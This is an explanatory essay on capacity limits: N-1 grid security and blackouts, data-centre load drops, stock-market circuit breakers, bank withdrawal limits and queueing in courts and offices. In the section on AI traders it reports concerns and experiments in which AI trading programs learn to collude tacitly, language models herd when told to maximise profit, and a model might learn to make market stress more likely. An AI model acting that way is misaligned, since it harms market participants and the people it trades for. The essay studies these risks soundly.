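Only the first row meets the criterion, so the lines may carry 200 MW in total rather than their full 300 MW. With ten such lines, only a tenth of the capacity would be idle. The limit is lower if the lines are not identical, because power divides according to their electrical properties rather than their ratings. If one of the three lines carries half the flow and the others a quarter each, losing one of the smaller two puts two-thirds of the flow on the busiest line, so the three may carry only 150 MW in total.

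In the simple case, the two lines that remain after a loss carry exactly 100 MW each. Neither overheats, but the grid no longer meets the criterion, because a second loss would put 200 MW on the last line. The operator has to start power stations in the city until the two lines carry 100 MW in total. North American operators generally have 30 minutes to get back within secure limits. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, operators in Europe must start remedial action "as soon as reasonably practicable".

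The idle third gives the operator time to do this. If each line fails once a year and failures are independent, there are three first failures a year. The chance that one of the two remaining lines fails within the next half hour is 2 × 0.5 / 8,760, or about 1 in 8,800. So about once in 2,900 years, the city would face a second failure before the operator had adjusted. If the adjustment took a day, this would happen about once in 61 years.

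### From the 1965 blackout to binding rules

On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario switched off one of five lines carrying power from a hydroelectric plant near Niagara towards Toronto. The relay had been set too low for the power flows that had since become normal. The power shifted to the other four lines, which switched off within about 2.5 seconds, and the surges that followed cut off electricity to about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States.

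In 1968, utilities set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its rules were voluntary until the United States made them enforceable after the 2003 blackout. NERC develops the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and either can enforce them, according to FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026).

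Under NERC's planning standard, TPL-001, planners apply the test years ahead. They simulate the loss of each generator, line or transformer, and then harder cases, such as a fault followed by a circuit breaker that fails to open, or the loss of two lines on the same towers. In some of the harder cases, they may plan to cut off customers. They must also study extreme events, such as the loss of every line in a corridor, but the standard does not require them to build a grid that could survive one. According to a slide deck from Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas, a revised version of the standard passed its final industry ballot in July 2026. European operators had long followed N-1 under agreements among themselves before the 2017 regulation made it EU law.

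### Three blackouts

Operators in North America broke the N-1 rule on 14 August 2003. The first major line that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost that afternoon sagged into a tree at 15:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated load. The joint US–Canadian task force found that the grid had been secure until then, and that FirstEnergy failed to make it secure again within 30 minutes. Its alarm software had stopped working almost an hour before the line failed, and its operators did not know. Two more lines touched trees by 15:41, and soon after 16:00 a cascade began that cut power to about 50 million people. The line's rating was valid only if someone kept the trees trimmed, much as a safe speed assumes that people in the car wear seat belts.

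Britain's failure on 9 August 2019 is harder to blame on the operator, which held about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection worked normally, but an offshore wind farm lost 737 MW, a gas plant lost 244 MW, and small generators connected to local networks lost about 150 MW. With roughly 210,000 megajoules of kinetic energy on the grid, a combined loss of 1,131 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.135 Hz per second. Many other small generators had relays set to disconnect them at 0.125 Hz per second, so the grid lost about another 350 MW. When the gas plant lost a further 210 MW, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers.

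The operator had met the criterion as it interpreted it, by covering the largest single loss, but one lightning strike caused several losses at once. Power was back within about 45 minutes. The railways were disrupted for longer because some trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, which they were supposed to tolerate, and needed a technician to restart them.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was mainly a voltage problem. A 49-member expert panel attributed it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generator disconnections, according to a summary of the panel's final report by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first blackout in continental Europe's interconnected grid to involve cascading generator disconnections along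 with rising voltage.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of continental Europe, which left a smaller margin before generators disconnected. To calm the oscillations, operators reduced exports and connected more lines, but this also raised the voltage. Many solar and wind plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so they did little to hold the voltage down. Each generator that disconnected while absorbing reactive power pushed the voltage up further, and others then disconnected. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes manufacturers' data showing that many inverters in small solar installations, the devices that connect panels to the grid, also switched off because of high voltage. They are sensitive to it even when the transmission grid is within its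 limits.

The N-1 test largely measured the wrong thing in Iberia. It does check voltage, but it is designed to show whether the grid could replace one lost component. The Iberian grid needed equipment that could absorb reactive power quickly as the voltage rose, which spare line capacity or generation would not have supplied. A simulation would have revealed the danger only if it had modelled when each generator would disconnect.

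### One cause, several losses

The estimate of one double failure in 2,900 years assumed that the lines fail independently. Suppose one failure in 100 has a common cause, such as an ice storm or wildfire, that takes out all three lines in the corridor. With three failures a year, this would happen about once in 33 years, making the city's risk almost 90 times as high. A fourth line would help much more on a different route than in the same corridor, where the same storm or fire would probably take it out too.

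The EU regulation defines an "exceptional contingency" as several simultaneous losses with a common cause, and operators must include some of these in their tests. NERC's planning cases for lines on shared towers serve the same purpose. But planners can only list causes they know about, and some common causes are hard to see on a map of the grid. When the main server in FirstEnergy's control room failed in 2003, its backup took over the same stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. Two AI services built on the same model could fail together in a similar way.

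### Should the rule take account of probability?

N-1 is a deterministic rule, since it treats every loss on the list alike, however likely. Critics would rather calculate the risk and pay only for security that is worth its cost. Suppose power from the three lines costs the city $5 per megawatt-hour less than local power. Leaving 100 MW of capacity idle then costs $500 an hour. Now suppose the lines carried 300 MW, and each failure forced the operator to cut off 100 MW of customers for an hour. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, each failure would cost $1 million. With three failures a year, the expected cost would be 3 / 8,760 × $1 million, or about $340 an hour, which is less than the cost of the idle capacity in this example.

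In a thunderstorm that makes failures ten times as likely, the expected cost is $3,400 an hour, and the idle capacity is well worth its cost. A fixed rule would provide too much security on calm days and perhaps too little on stormy ones.

But the calculation leaves out the chance that an overload spreads. Estimates of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. If one failure in 1,000 set off a $5 billion blackout, that would add about $1,700 an hour to the expected cost, and the idle capacity would be worth paying for even in good weather. If only one in 100,000 did, that would add about $17 an hour. Whether the idle capacity is worth paying for therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, because large blackouts are so rare.

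The best argument for keeping N-1 is that operators can apply it without knowing the probability of a failure, and a regulator can check afterwards whether they did. It also protects neighbouring grids, which would share the damage from a cascade but not the savings from running lines closer to their limits. N-1 can be combined to some extent with estimates of probability. When thunderstorms approach New York City, the state's grid operator runs the lines into the city as if it had already lost one of them. This uses the weather forecast without needing an exact failure rate.

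### Data centres that disconnect together

Planners have usually worried about losing generation, but on 10 July 2024 the grid in northern Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how a failed lightning arrestor short-circuited a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment switched the line back on several times in case the fault had cleared, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds and cut local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

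Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips. But many had a control scheme that counts the dips and typically moves the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours, because staff had to reconnect it by hand. With less power flowing, voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supplied reactive power.

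No single site was large enough to cause this. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each. An N-1 test that removed any one of them would have revealed no problem. The sites failed together because they experienced the same voltage dips and many had similar controls. NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted such losses.

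A larger event of the same kind happened on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the findings of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, and of the local utility, Dominion. A conductor pulled loose from a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused a connection to overheat. The protection cleared each fault within two or three cycles, as designed, but data centres still moved about 2,970 MW to backup power. The resulting high voltage caused a further transfer of about 1,100 MW, a smaller version of the feedback in Iberia. PJM puts the net transfer at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has experienced.

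The grid's frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. The grid passed the usual N-1 test, since it lost one line and kept running. But that test would have given the wrong prediction of what losing the line would do, because it was based on the assumption that customers would stay connected.

NERC has moved gradually from advice to binding rules. It issued recommendations in September 2025, and the replies showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). This May 2026 alert set out seven "essential actions". NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the matter was urgent because load losses and oscillations were happening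 within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react. A commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), notes that companies had to answer 33 questions about the actions but faced no penalty for failing to carry them out.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest transfer, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. Three drafts cover how data centres connect and what modelling data is needed, how the centres communicate with grid operators, and how their protection equipment works with the grid's (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*). The rules would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC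 in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

The size threshold for registration may miss some of the risk. A hundred 40 MW data centres with identical controls could all react to the same dip and drop 4,000 MW, yet none of them would have to register. The Virginia figures don't show how many real sites fall below the threshold, since one site can have several connection points. A limit on how much load may share the same disconnection settings would address the common cause more directly.

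NERC's first standards also omit the most obvious remedy, which is to require data centres to stay connected through a specified minimum voltage dip. NERC's working group has drafted such a requirement, and Wharton expects it to become part of a standard in 2027. PJM isn't waiting for that standard, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) describes its own proposal to keep large computing loads connected during disturbances. The physical limits of lines and generators have changed little since 1965, but the largest sudden loss of data-centre load in PJM's area more than doubled in two years.

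## Circuit breakers and speed limits in automated markets

In a stock market, a circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move by a set amount. The name comes from the electrical device, which cuts the current before the wire overheats. Engineers can measure how much current a wire can take, but it is much less clear what a 7% fall in share prices would damage. American exchanges have changed their trigger levels three times since 1988.

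### How a market-wide halt works

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, describes the procedure. Each morning, a data processor calculates three trigger levels from the previous day's closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the index closed at 6,000, the trigger levels are 5,580 (a 7% fall), 5,220 (13%) and 4,800 (20%). The processor checks the index every second from 9:30, when the market opens.

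If the index falls to the first level, the exchanges stop trading in every share and share option for 15 minutes. Traders can still enter and cancel orders at most exchanges. Each stock then reopens through an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. A fall to the second level causes another 15-minute halt. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can begin after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

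### A speed limit for single stocks

A second system, called limit-up limit-down, stops anyone from trading an individual stock too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side of that average for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. LULD Plan, the system's official website, gives the example of a $25 stock that can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

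If the lowest price at which anyone will sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy all the shares offered at that price or cancel the orders. Otherwise, the exchange pauses trading in the stock for at least five minutes. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions on which a stock reached its band in 2025, only 11% of which led to a pause.

Because the bands follow the price, they limit how fast a stock falls rather than how far. If a stock trades evenly and loses 1% a minute, its five-minute average stays only about 2.5% above the current price. A slight lag in updating the average can add about a percentage point, but the stock still never reaches a 5% band, so it could lose 45% in an hour without a trading pause. A stock losing 2% a minute would hit the band within minutes.

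### Where the trigger levels came from

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6%. Some trading came to an unplanned stop because buyers disappeared and order systems could not keep up. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, concluded that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It saw the unplanned stops as a sign that the market had reached the natural limit of its liquidity, meaning investors' ability to sell without moving the price much.

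The exchanges set the first triggers without measuring that limit. They chose falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, 250 points shrank to less than 4% by January 1997, so the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points.

That October, the Dow fell 350 points and the rule stopped trading for the first time. The fall was only 4.54%, a size the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, found little evidence that liquidity had been running out. The market reopened after half an hour, fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and closed for the day. Gould (1988), then a senior Treasury official, had warned nine years earlier that narrow limits with frequent shutdowns would be self-defeating.

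In 1998 the exchanges changed the triggers for halting trading to falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, which proved too loose for the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A fund manager's program was selling futures on the S&P 500 at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The Dow fell about 9% over those minutes and then rebounded. Share trading never stopped because the fall did not reach the 10% trigger, which also did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

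At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to enter orders. The timing supports this, although we cannot know from one episode what would have happened without the pause. According to the futures trade association FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. The pause did not protect individual shares, some of which went on to trade at one cent.

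The SEC approved limit-up limit-down in 2012, along with the current triggers of 7%, 13% and 20%. The MWCB Working Group says the industry had in effect decided to "split the difference" between levels that had seemed too low in 1997 and too high in 2010.

### How the halts have performed

On 24 August 2015, the market-wide halt, which triggers at a 7% fall, failed because the index was out of date. Many stocks opened late on the New York Stock Exchange that morning, and the S&P 500 used their Friday closing prices until they did. The official index fell only 5.2%, but with live prices the same shares were down 8%, according to an SEC staff note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

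The limits on individual securities had the opposite problem. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but they could not do so confidently when many of those shares had not started trading. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Like the data centres in Virginia, these funds were separate units responding to the same disturbance. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the bands and the reopening rules also slowed the rebound.

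The market-wide halts worked as designed in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 triggered four of them.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

All the stocks in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. But staff at the futures exchange had to manually halt trading, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the minute or so this took.

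Independent support for that conclusion is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, but that investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that selling pressure eased after the halts, though the federation represents the exchanges that run the circuit breakers. The Federal Reserve was also intervening on a huge scale that month, so the effect of a 15-minute halt is hard to isolate.

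A trigger that is rare in one market can be routine in another. South Korea halts trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8% down for a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that this had happened at least eight times in 2026 by the end of July, twice on consecutive days. The first US trigger is a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which happened within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The sell-off in AI stocks described in Troise and Veiga's *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (2026) took the index only about halfway to that trigger.

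### The magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches because they fear being locked in. Suppose 100 traders want to sell today, and each expects to gain 1% by waiting for a better price. If the market closes first, 80 of them will lose 4%. The other 20 owe money tonight and will lose 9%. If q is the chance of closure and L the loss from being locked in, a trader should wait only if

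(1 − q) × 1% > q × L

The 20 urgent traders therefore sell once q exceeds 10%, and the other 80 sell once it exceeds 20%. If the index drops far enough to raise q to 12%, only the urgent traders sell, but their selling pushes the index closer to the trigger. If that raises q to 25%, the other 80 sell too, and the market closes. Without the rule, none of the traders would have had this reason to sell early.

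If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and costs an ordinary trader 0.5%, that trader will wait until q reaches 67%. The magnet effect should therefore be strongest when a halt is long and the trigger is close. China's rule met both conditions, because after the first halt the market was only two percentage points from closing for the day. SEC staff had criticised the American rule of 1997 for much the same design. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a full mathematical model, in which the rule makes the market more volatile and more likely to reach the trigger.

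Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that the prices of individual stocks in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, where panic selling should show up. Evidence from money market funds is more worrying. From 2016, some American funds could suspend withdrawals if their most liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found that investors left faster in March 2020 as a fund came closer to that threshold. In 2023, the SEC removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals in this way.

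The MWCB Working Group sees no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% trigger, because the index kept falling after each halt in March 2020 and settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. This is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how traders behave before a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after most of the bad news had arrived overnight. Traders had time to watch the index approach the trigger only on 18 March, when it took about two hours to get there. That slow approach fits the model's prediction for a short halt, but it is only one day's trading.

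### Checks on orders and delays

A price trigger acts only after orders have moved the market, but brokers can check each order before they send it. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders that are obviously wrong or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lacked those controls when a faulty software update reactivated old code on one of its servers on 1 August 2012. Over 45 minutes, the firm made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million and was left with about $6.6 billion of unwanted long and short positions. The account involved had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions had built up evenly, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading after about one second. In 2013 the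 SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

Other controls slow orders down. IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles (61 km) of coiled fibre. This gives IEX time to receive price changes from other exchanges and update certain waiting orders before faster traders can trade against them at outdated prices.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a larger change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and match them at a single price. In continuous trading, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster than another wins every race between them to react to news. With auctions every tenth of a second, that advantage matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before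 an auction, which is 0.1% of the time.

Both designs reduce the reward for being slightly faster, but neither would do much to stop a crash. Knight's program could have lost money just as steadily in a market that held ten auctions a second.

### Bank withdrawals without a speed limit

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023. By the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insured limit, many of its customers knew each other, and they could move millions from a phone. The bank tried to move assets to the Federal Reserve to borrow against them but ran out of time. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

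A velocity limit caps how much money can leave in a given period. If the bank had been able to limit withdrawals to 5% of its deposits a day, or about $8.5 billion, paying out the $142 billion would have taken 17 days. That would have been long enough to pledge its assets or find a buyer. It would not have recovered the bank's large losses on bonds, though, and many customers needed the money to pay wages. Depositors who knew about the limit might also have run earlier, for the same reason that traders sell before a halt. (Economists have studied such runs for decades.)

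Limits on individual accounts are easier to justify, because they mostly protect the account holder. Since October 2025, Singapore's main retail banks have delayed or rejected digital transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within 24 hours, if the account holds at least S$50,000. A fraudster who gains access to S$100,000 can therefore take about half before the bank intervenes, and the customer has a day to notice. A cap on each payment would give much less protection, because a program can send many payments just below the cap.

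### What the numbers are based on

Some of these limits come from something people can measure, while others are a matter of judgement.

| Control | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halts | 7%, 13% and 20% | Compromise between earlier levels |
| US overnight price bands | 20% | Existing practice at private trading venues |
| IEX delay | 350 microseconds | Time for prices to arrive from other exchanges |
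| Collateral for futures | Usually covers at least 99% of estimated price moves over a set period | Past price movements |

The newest price bands are for overnight trading, which American exchanges planned to begin on 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The main exchanges had no record of overnight trading, so they had to choose a limit in advance. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) explains that they chose 20% to match the bands that private venues already used at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves this as a temporary measure, with no automatic pauses, until the exchanges have enough data to propose something better. This is a sensible way to start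 without incident data, but the 20% limit is still a convention.

Collateral could provide a firmer basis for deciding when to halt trading. Suppose traders put up 8% of the value of their futures contracts, and prices could fall another 2% after a halt while brokers collect more collateral. A halt after a 6% fall would leave just enough collateral to cover the further losses, but a halt after a 7% fall would come too late. The right trigger would differ between traders, however, and would change whenever clearing houses adjusted their requirements.

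Liquidity is closer to what the Brady report meant, but it can disappear just when traders need it. In the first minutes of trading on 24 August 2015, the number of shares on offer or wanted near the current price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below for exchange-traded products. A trigger based on normal liquidity would have overestimated what the market could absorb by a factor of three to ten. Unlike liquidity, the human body's tolerance of a crash doesn't fall when other people are frightened.

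The length of a halt has a better basis than the threshold that triggers it. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, but much longer to read the news, decide on a price and enter an order. Exchanges also need time to match the orders that build up. They cut the first halt from an hour to 30 minutes in 1996 because their systems had become faster, and the 2012 rules cut it to 15 minutes. Exchanges can test whether 15 minutes is enough by measuring how quickly stocks reopen.

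### AI traders and payment agents

Automated trading is decades old, but AI agents could make more of the decisions themselves. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once. It also said a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

Experiments partly support the concern about coordination. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put trading programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market. The programs learned to earn more than they would have in real competition, without communicating or being told to collude. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people.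 The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information, but they could be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and herding was the best way to do it. Both studies used simplified markets, so they show which behaviours are possible but not how likely a crash is.

Price bands apply to AI agents and pension funds alike, and no one needs to know which model placed an order. The right length for a pause may be harder to set. If AI agents do most of the trading, they could assess new prices within seconds, which would favor shorter halts. But the owner of a faulty agent needs time to find the fault and switch the agent off. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to do that with ordinary software, so a five-minute pause would not have been enough. An enforced limit on the firm's positions would have worked even if no one had diagnosed the problem.

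In September 2025, Google published a protocol that lets people sign a digital instruction to an AI payment agent, with conditions such as a maximum price. This limits what one agent can spend for one customer, but not what many agents can do together. If a million customers of one bank each let an agent move up to $5,000 a day, the agents could withdraw $5 billion in a day without breaking any of their limits. If many of them ran on the same model and read the same rumour about the bank, they might do it within minutes. To prevent that, the bank would need to limit total withdrawals based on how quickly it can raise cash, without prompting the agents to withdraw early.

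## How to calculate the capacity of an institution staffed by people

The staff of a court or a benefits office can finish only so many cases a week. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates that number to how long people wait. According to Green's *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a guide for hospital managers, A. K. Erlang developed the theory in the early 1900s to work out how much capacity the Danish telephone system needed.

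### An office that can close 100 cases a week

If an office can close 100 cases a week, that is its capacity. The arrival rate is the number of new cases a week, and utilisation is the arrival rate divided by capacity. With 80 new cases a week, utilisation is 80%.

Queues form well before utilisation reaches 100%, because cases arrive unevenly. Staff who run out of work on a quiet Tuesday can't save the spare hours for a busy Thursday. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random, the office handles them one at a time, and most are short while a few are long. The mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is then

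W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

In a 40-hour, five-day week, this gives:

| Arrivals per week | Mean time to close a case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 1 day | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps rising | Grows by 10 a week |

Going from 80 to 95 arrivals a week adds six working hours to the average case, and going from 95 to 99 adds four working days. At 110 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by ten cases every week. After a year it reaches 520 cases, and a new case waits more than five weeks. If arrivals then dropped to 95, the backlog would shrink by only five cases a week and take two years to clear.

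The last column of the table comes from Little's law, under which the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case stays open. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the law works because an item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. It holds whatever order staff take the cases in. An office with 190 open files and 95 arrivals a week can use it to work out that cases stay open for about two weeks on average, without timing any of them.

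The formula for W treats the office as one worker who needs 24 minutes per case. Ten caseworkers who each need four hours per case have the same capacity, but they couldn't finish a typical case in two hours. Near full capacity the difference hardly matters, because cases spend most of their time waiting. At 99 arrivals, the ten-worker version of the model gives 1.06 weeks, compared with one week in the table.

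### Cases of uneven length

Kingman's approximation covers offices whose work is more or less variable than the simplest model assumes:

mean wait before work starts ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

Here ρ is utilisation, τ is the average working time per case, cₐ measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and cₛ measures how much the working time per case varies. Both cₐ and cₛ are calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the simplest model both equal 1, so the middle term is also 1.

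Suppose 90% of the office's cases take 10 minutes and the other 10% take two and a half hours. The average is still 24 minutes, but cₛ² rises to about 3.1, which doubles the middle term. At 95 arrivals a week, the average case takes two days instead of one. To get back to one day, the office would have to limit itself to about 90 cases a week.

A tool that saves time on average can still make tasks wait longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares a team that spends about an hour on each task with one that spends half an hour checking an AI draft. In 15% of the AI cases, an error gets past the check and causes long repairs, which brings the average human time per task to 51 minutes. With one task arriving every two hours, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted team. The AI-assisted team has the shorter wait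 only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual team is close to its capacity. These figures are illustrative, and a real team would need to record its own repair times to know whether AI would shorten its waits.

### More cases or heavier cases

Now suppose the 100-case office receives 85 cases a week, which it closes in less than three hours on average. Then each case starts to take 25% longer, perhaps because documents are longer or there are more appeals. Capacity falls from 100 to 80 cases a week and utilisation rises from 85% to 106%, so the backlog grows by five cases a week even though the number of applications hasn't changed.

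A 25% rise in the number of cases would have caused the same overload. Arrivals would be about 106 a week, and after a year the backlog would be 325 cases of 24 minutes each, or 130 hours of work. With heavier cases, the backlog is 260 cases of 30 minutes each, which is also 130 hours. A manager who watches the number of applications would notice the rise in cases before the backlog appeared, but not the increase in time per case.

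### How people bend the formulas

Offices rarely build up the backlog that the arithmetic predicts, partly because staff speed up. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found that a 10% increase in load shortened cardiothoracic surgery patients' hospital stays by two days. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, another hospital study, found that as wards fill, stays first lengthen, then shorten because staff work harder, and finally lengthen again when staff can no longer compensate. Capacity therefore depends partly on load, which makes it harder to treat as a fixed limit.

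Green points out that a queue can be stable even when demand exceeds capacity, if enough people leave it or never join. If 1% of the people waiting gave up each week, the backlog at the office with 110 arrivals would settle at about 1,000 cases. It would stop growing only because ten people a week were leaving without a decision, which would offset the excess arrivals.

Triage, which means taking urgent cases first, protects people with urgent cases but makes everyone else wait longer. Suppose a fifth of the office's 95 weekly cases are urgent and take as long to handle as the rest. With triage, urgent cases take less than an hour on average, while the others take almost ten hours instead of the eight they would take without it. The overall average stays the same. If 110 cases arrived each week, urgent cases would still go through quickly and the growing backlog would consist entirely of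 the others, so a manager who monitored only urgent cases would not see the problem.

Batching can raise capacity because staff save time by handling similar cases together, but it also adds delay. If an office decides one type of case only on Fridays, those cases wait half a week on average, even when staff are free.

The hardest response to detect is doing each case less thoroughly. With 110 arrivals a week, the office can stop its backlog from growing by spending 21.8 minutes on each case instead of 24. Its measured productivity would then rise by 10%. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found possible evidence of this in a trauma department, where overworked doctors generated less revenue per patient. That may reflect hurried paperwork rather than worse treatment, but patients and managers would struggle to detect either from waiting times.

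Bartolucci and Vivo show why a sensible reviewer would skip some checks under pressure. Checking one draft delays all the others, so each check causes more total delay when the queue is long. In one of their examples, when risky drafts become more common and the queue gets busier, the reviewer's best policy changes from checking any draft with at least an 11% chance of error to checking only those with at least a 33% chance. The result applies to an idealised reviewer, but it suggests that errors could start to rise while the queue still looks manageable.

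### Measuring a court's workload in minutes

Courts have a way to account for heavier cases, called a weighted caseload study. The National Center for State Courts' *Wisconsin Judicial Needs Assessment Study* (2026) is a recent example. For four weeks in autumn 2025, 99% of the state's circuit judges and court commissioners recorded how they spent their time. The researchers scaled this up to a year and divided it by the number of filings to get an average time, or weight, for each type of case. Divorces took 3.12 million minutes a year for 16,214 filings, so a divorce has a weight of 193 minutes. The number of officials needed is then

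officials = total of (filings × minutes per case) / minutes available per official

Each official has 75,096 minutes a year for casework, based on 208.6 working days with six hours of casework each. The rest of the working day goes to breaks, administration and other duties. By this calculation, Wisconsin needs 379.1 full-time officials and has 348.2, so utilisation is about 109%.

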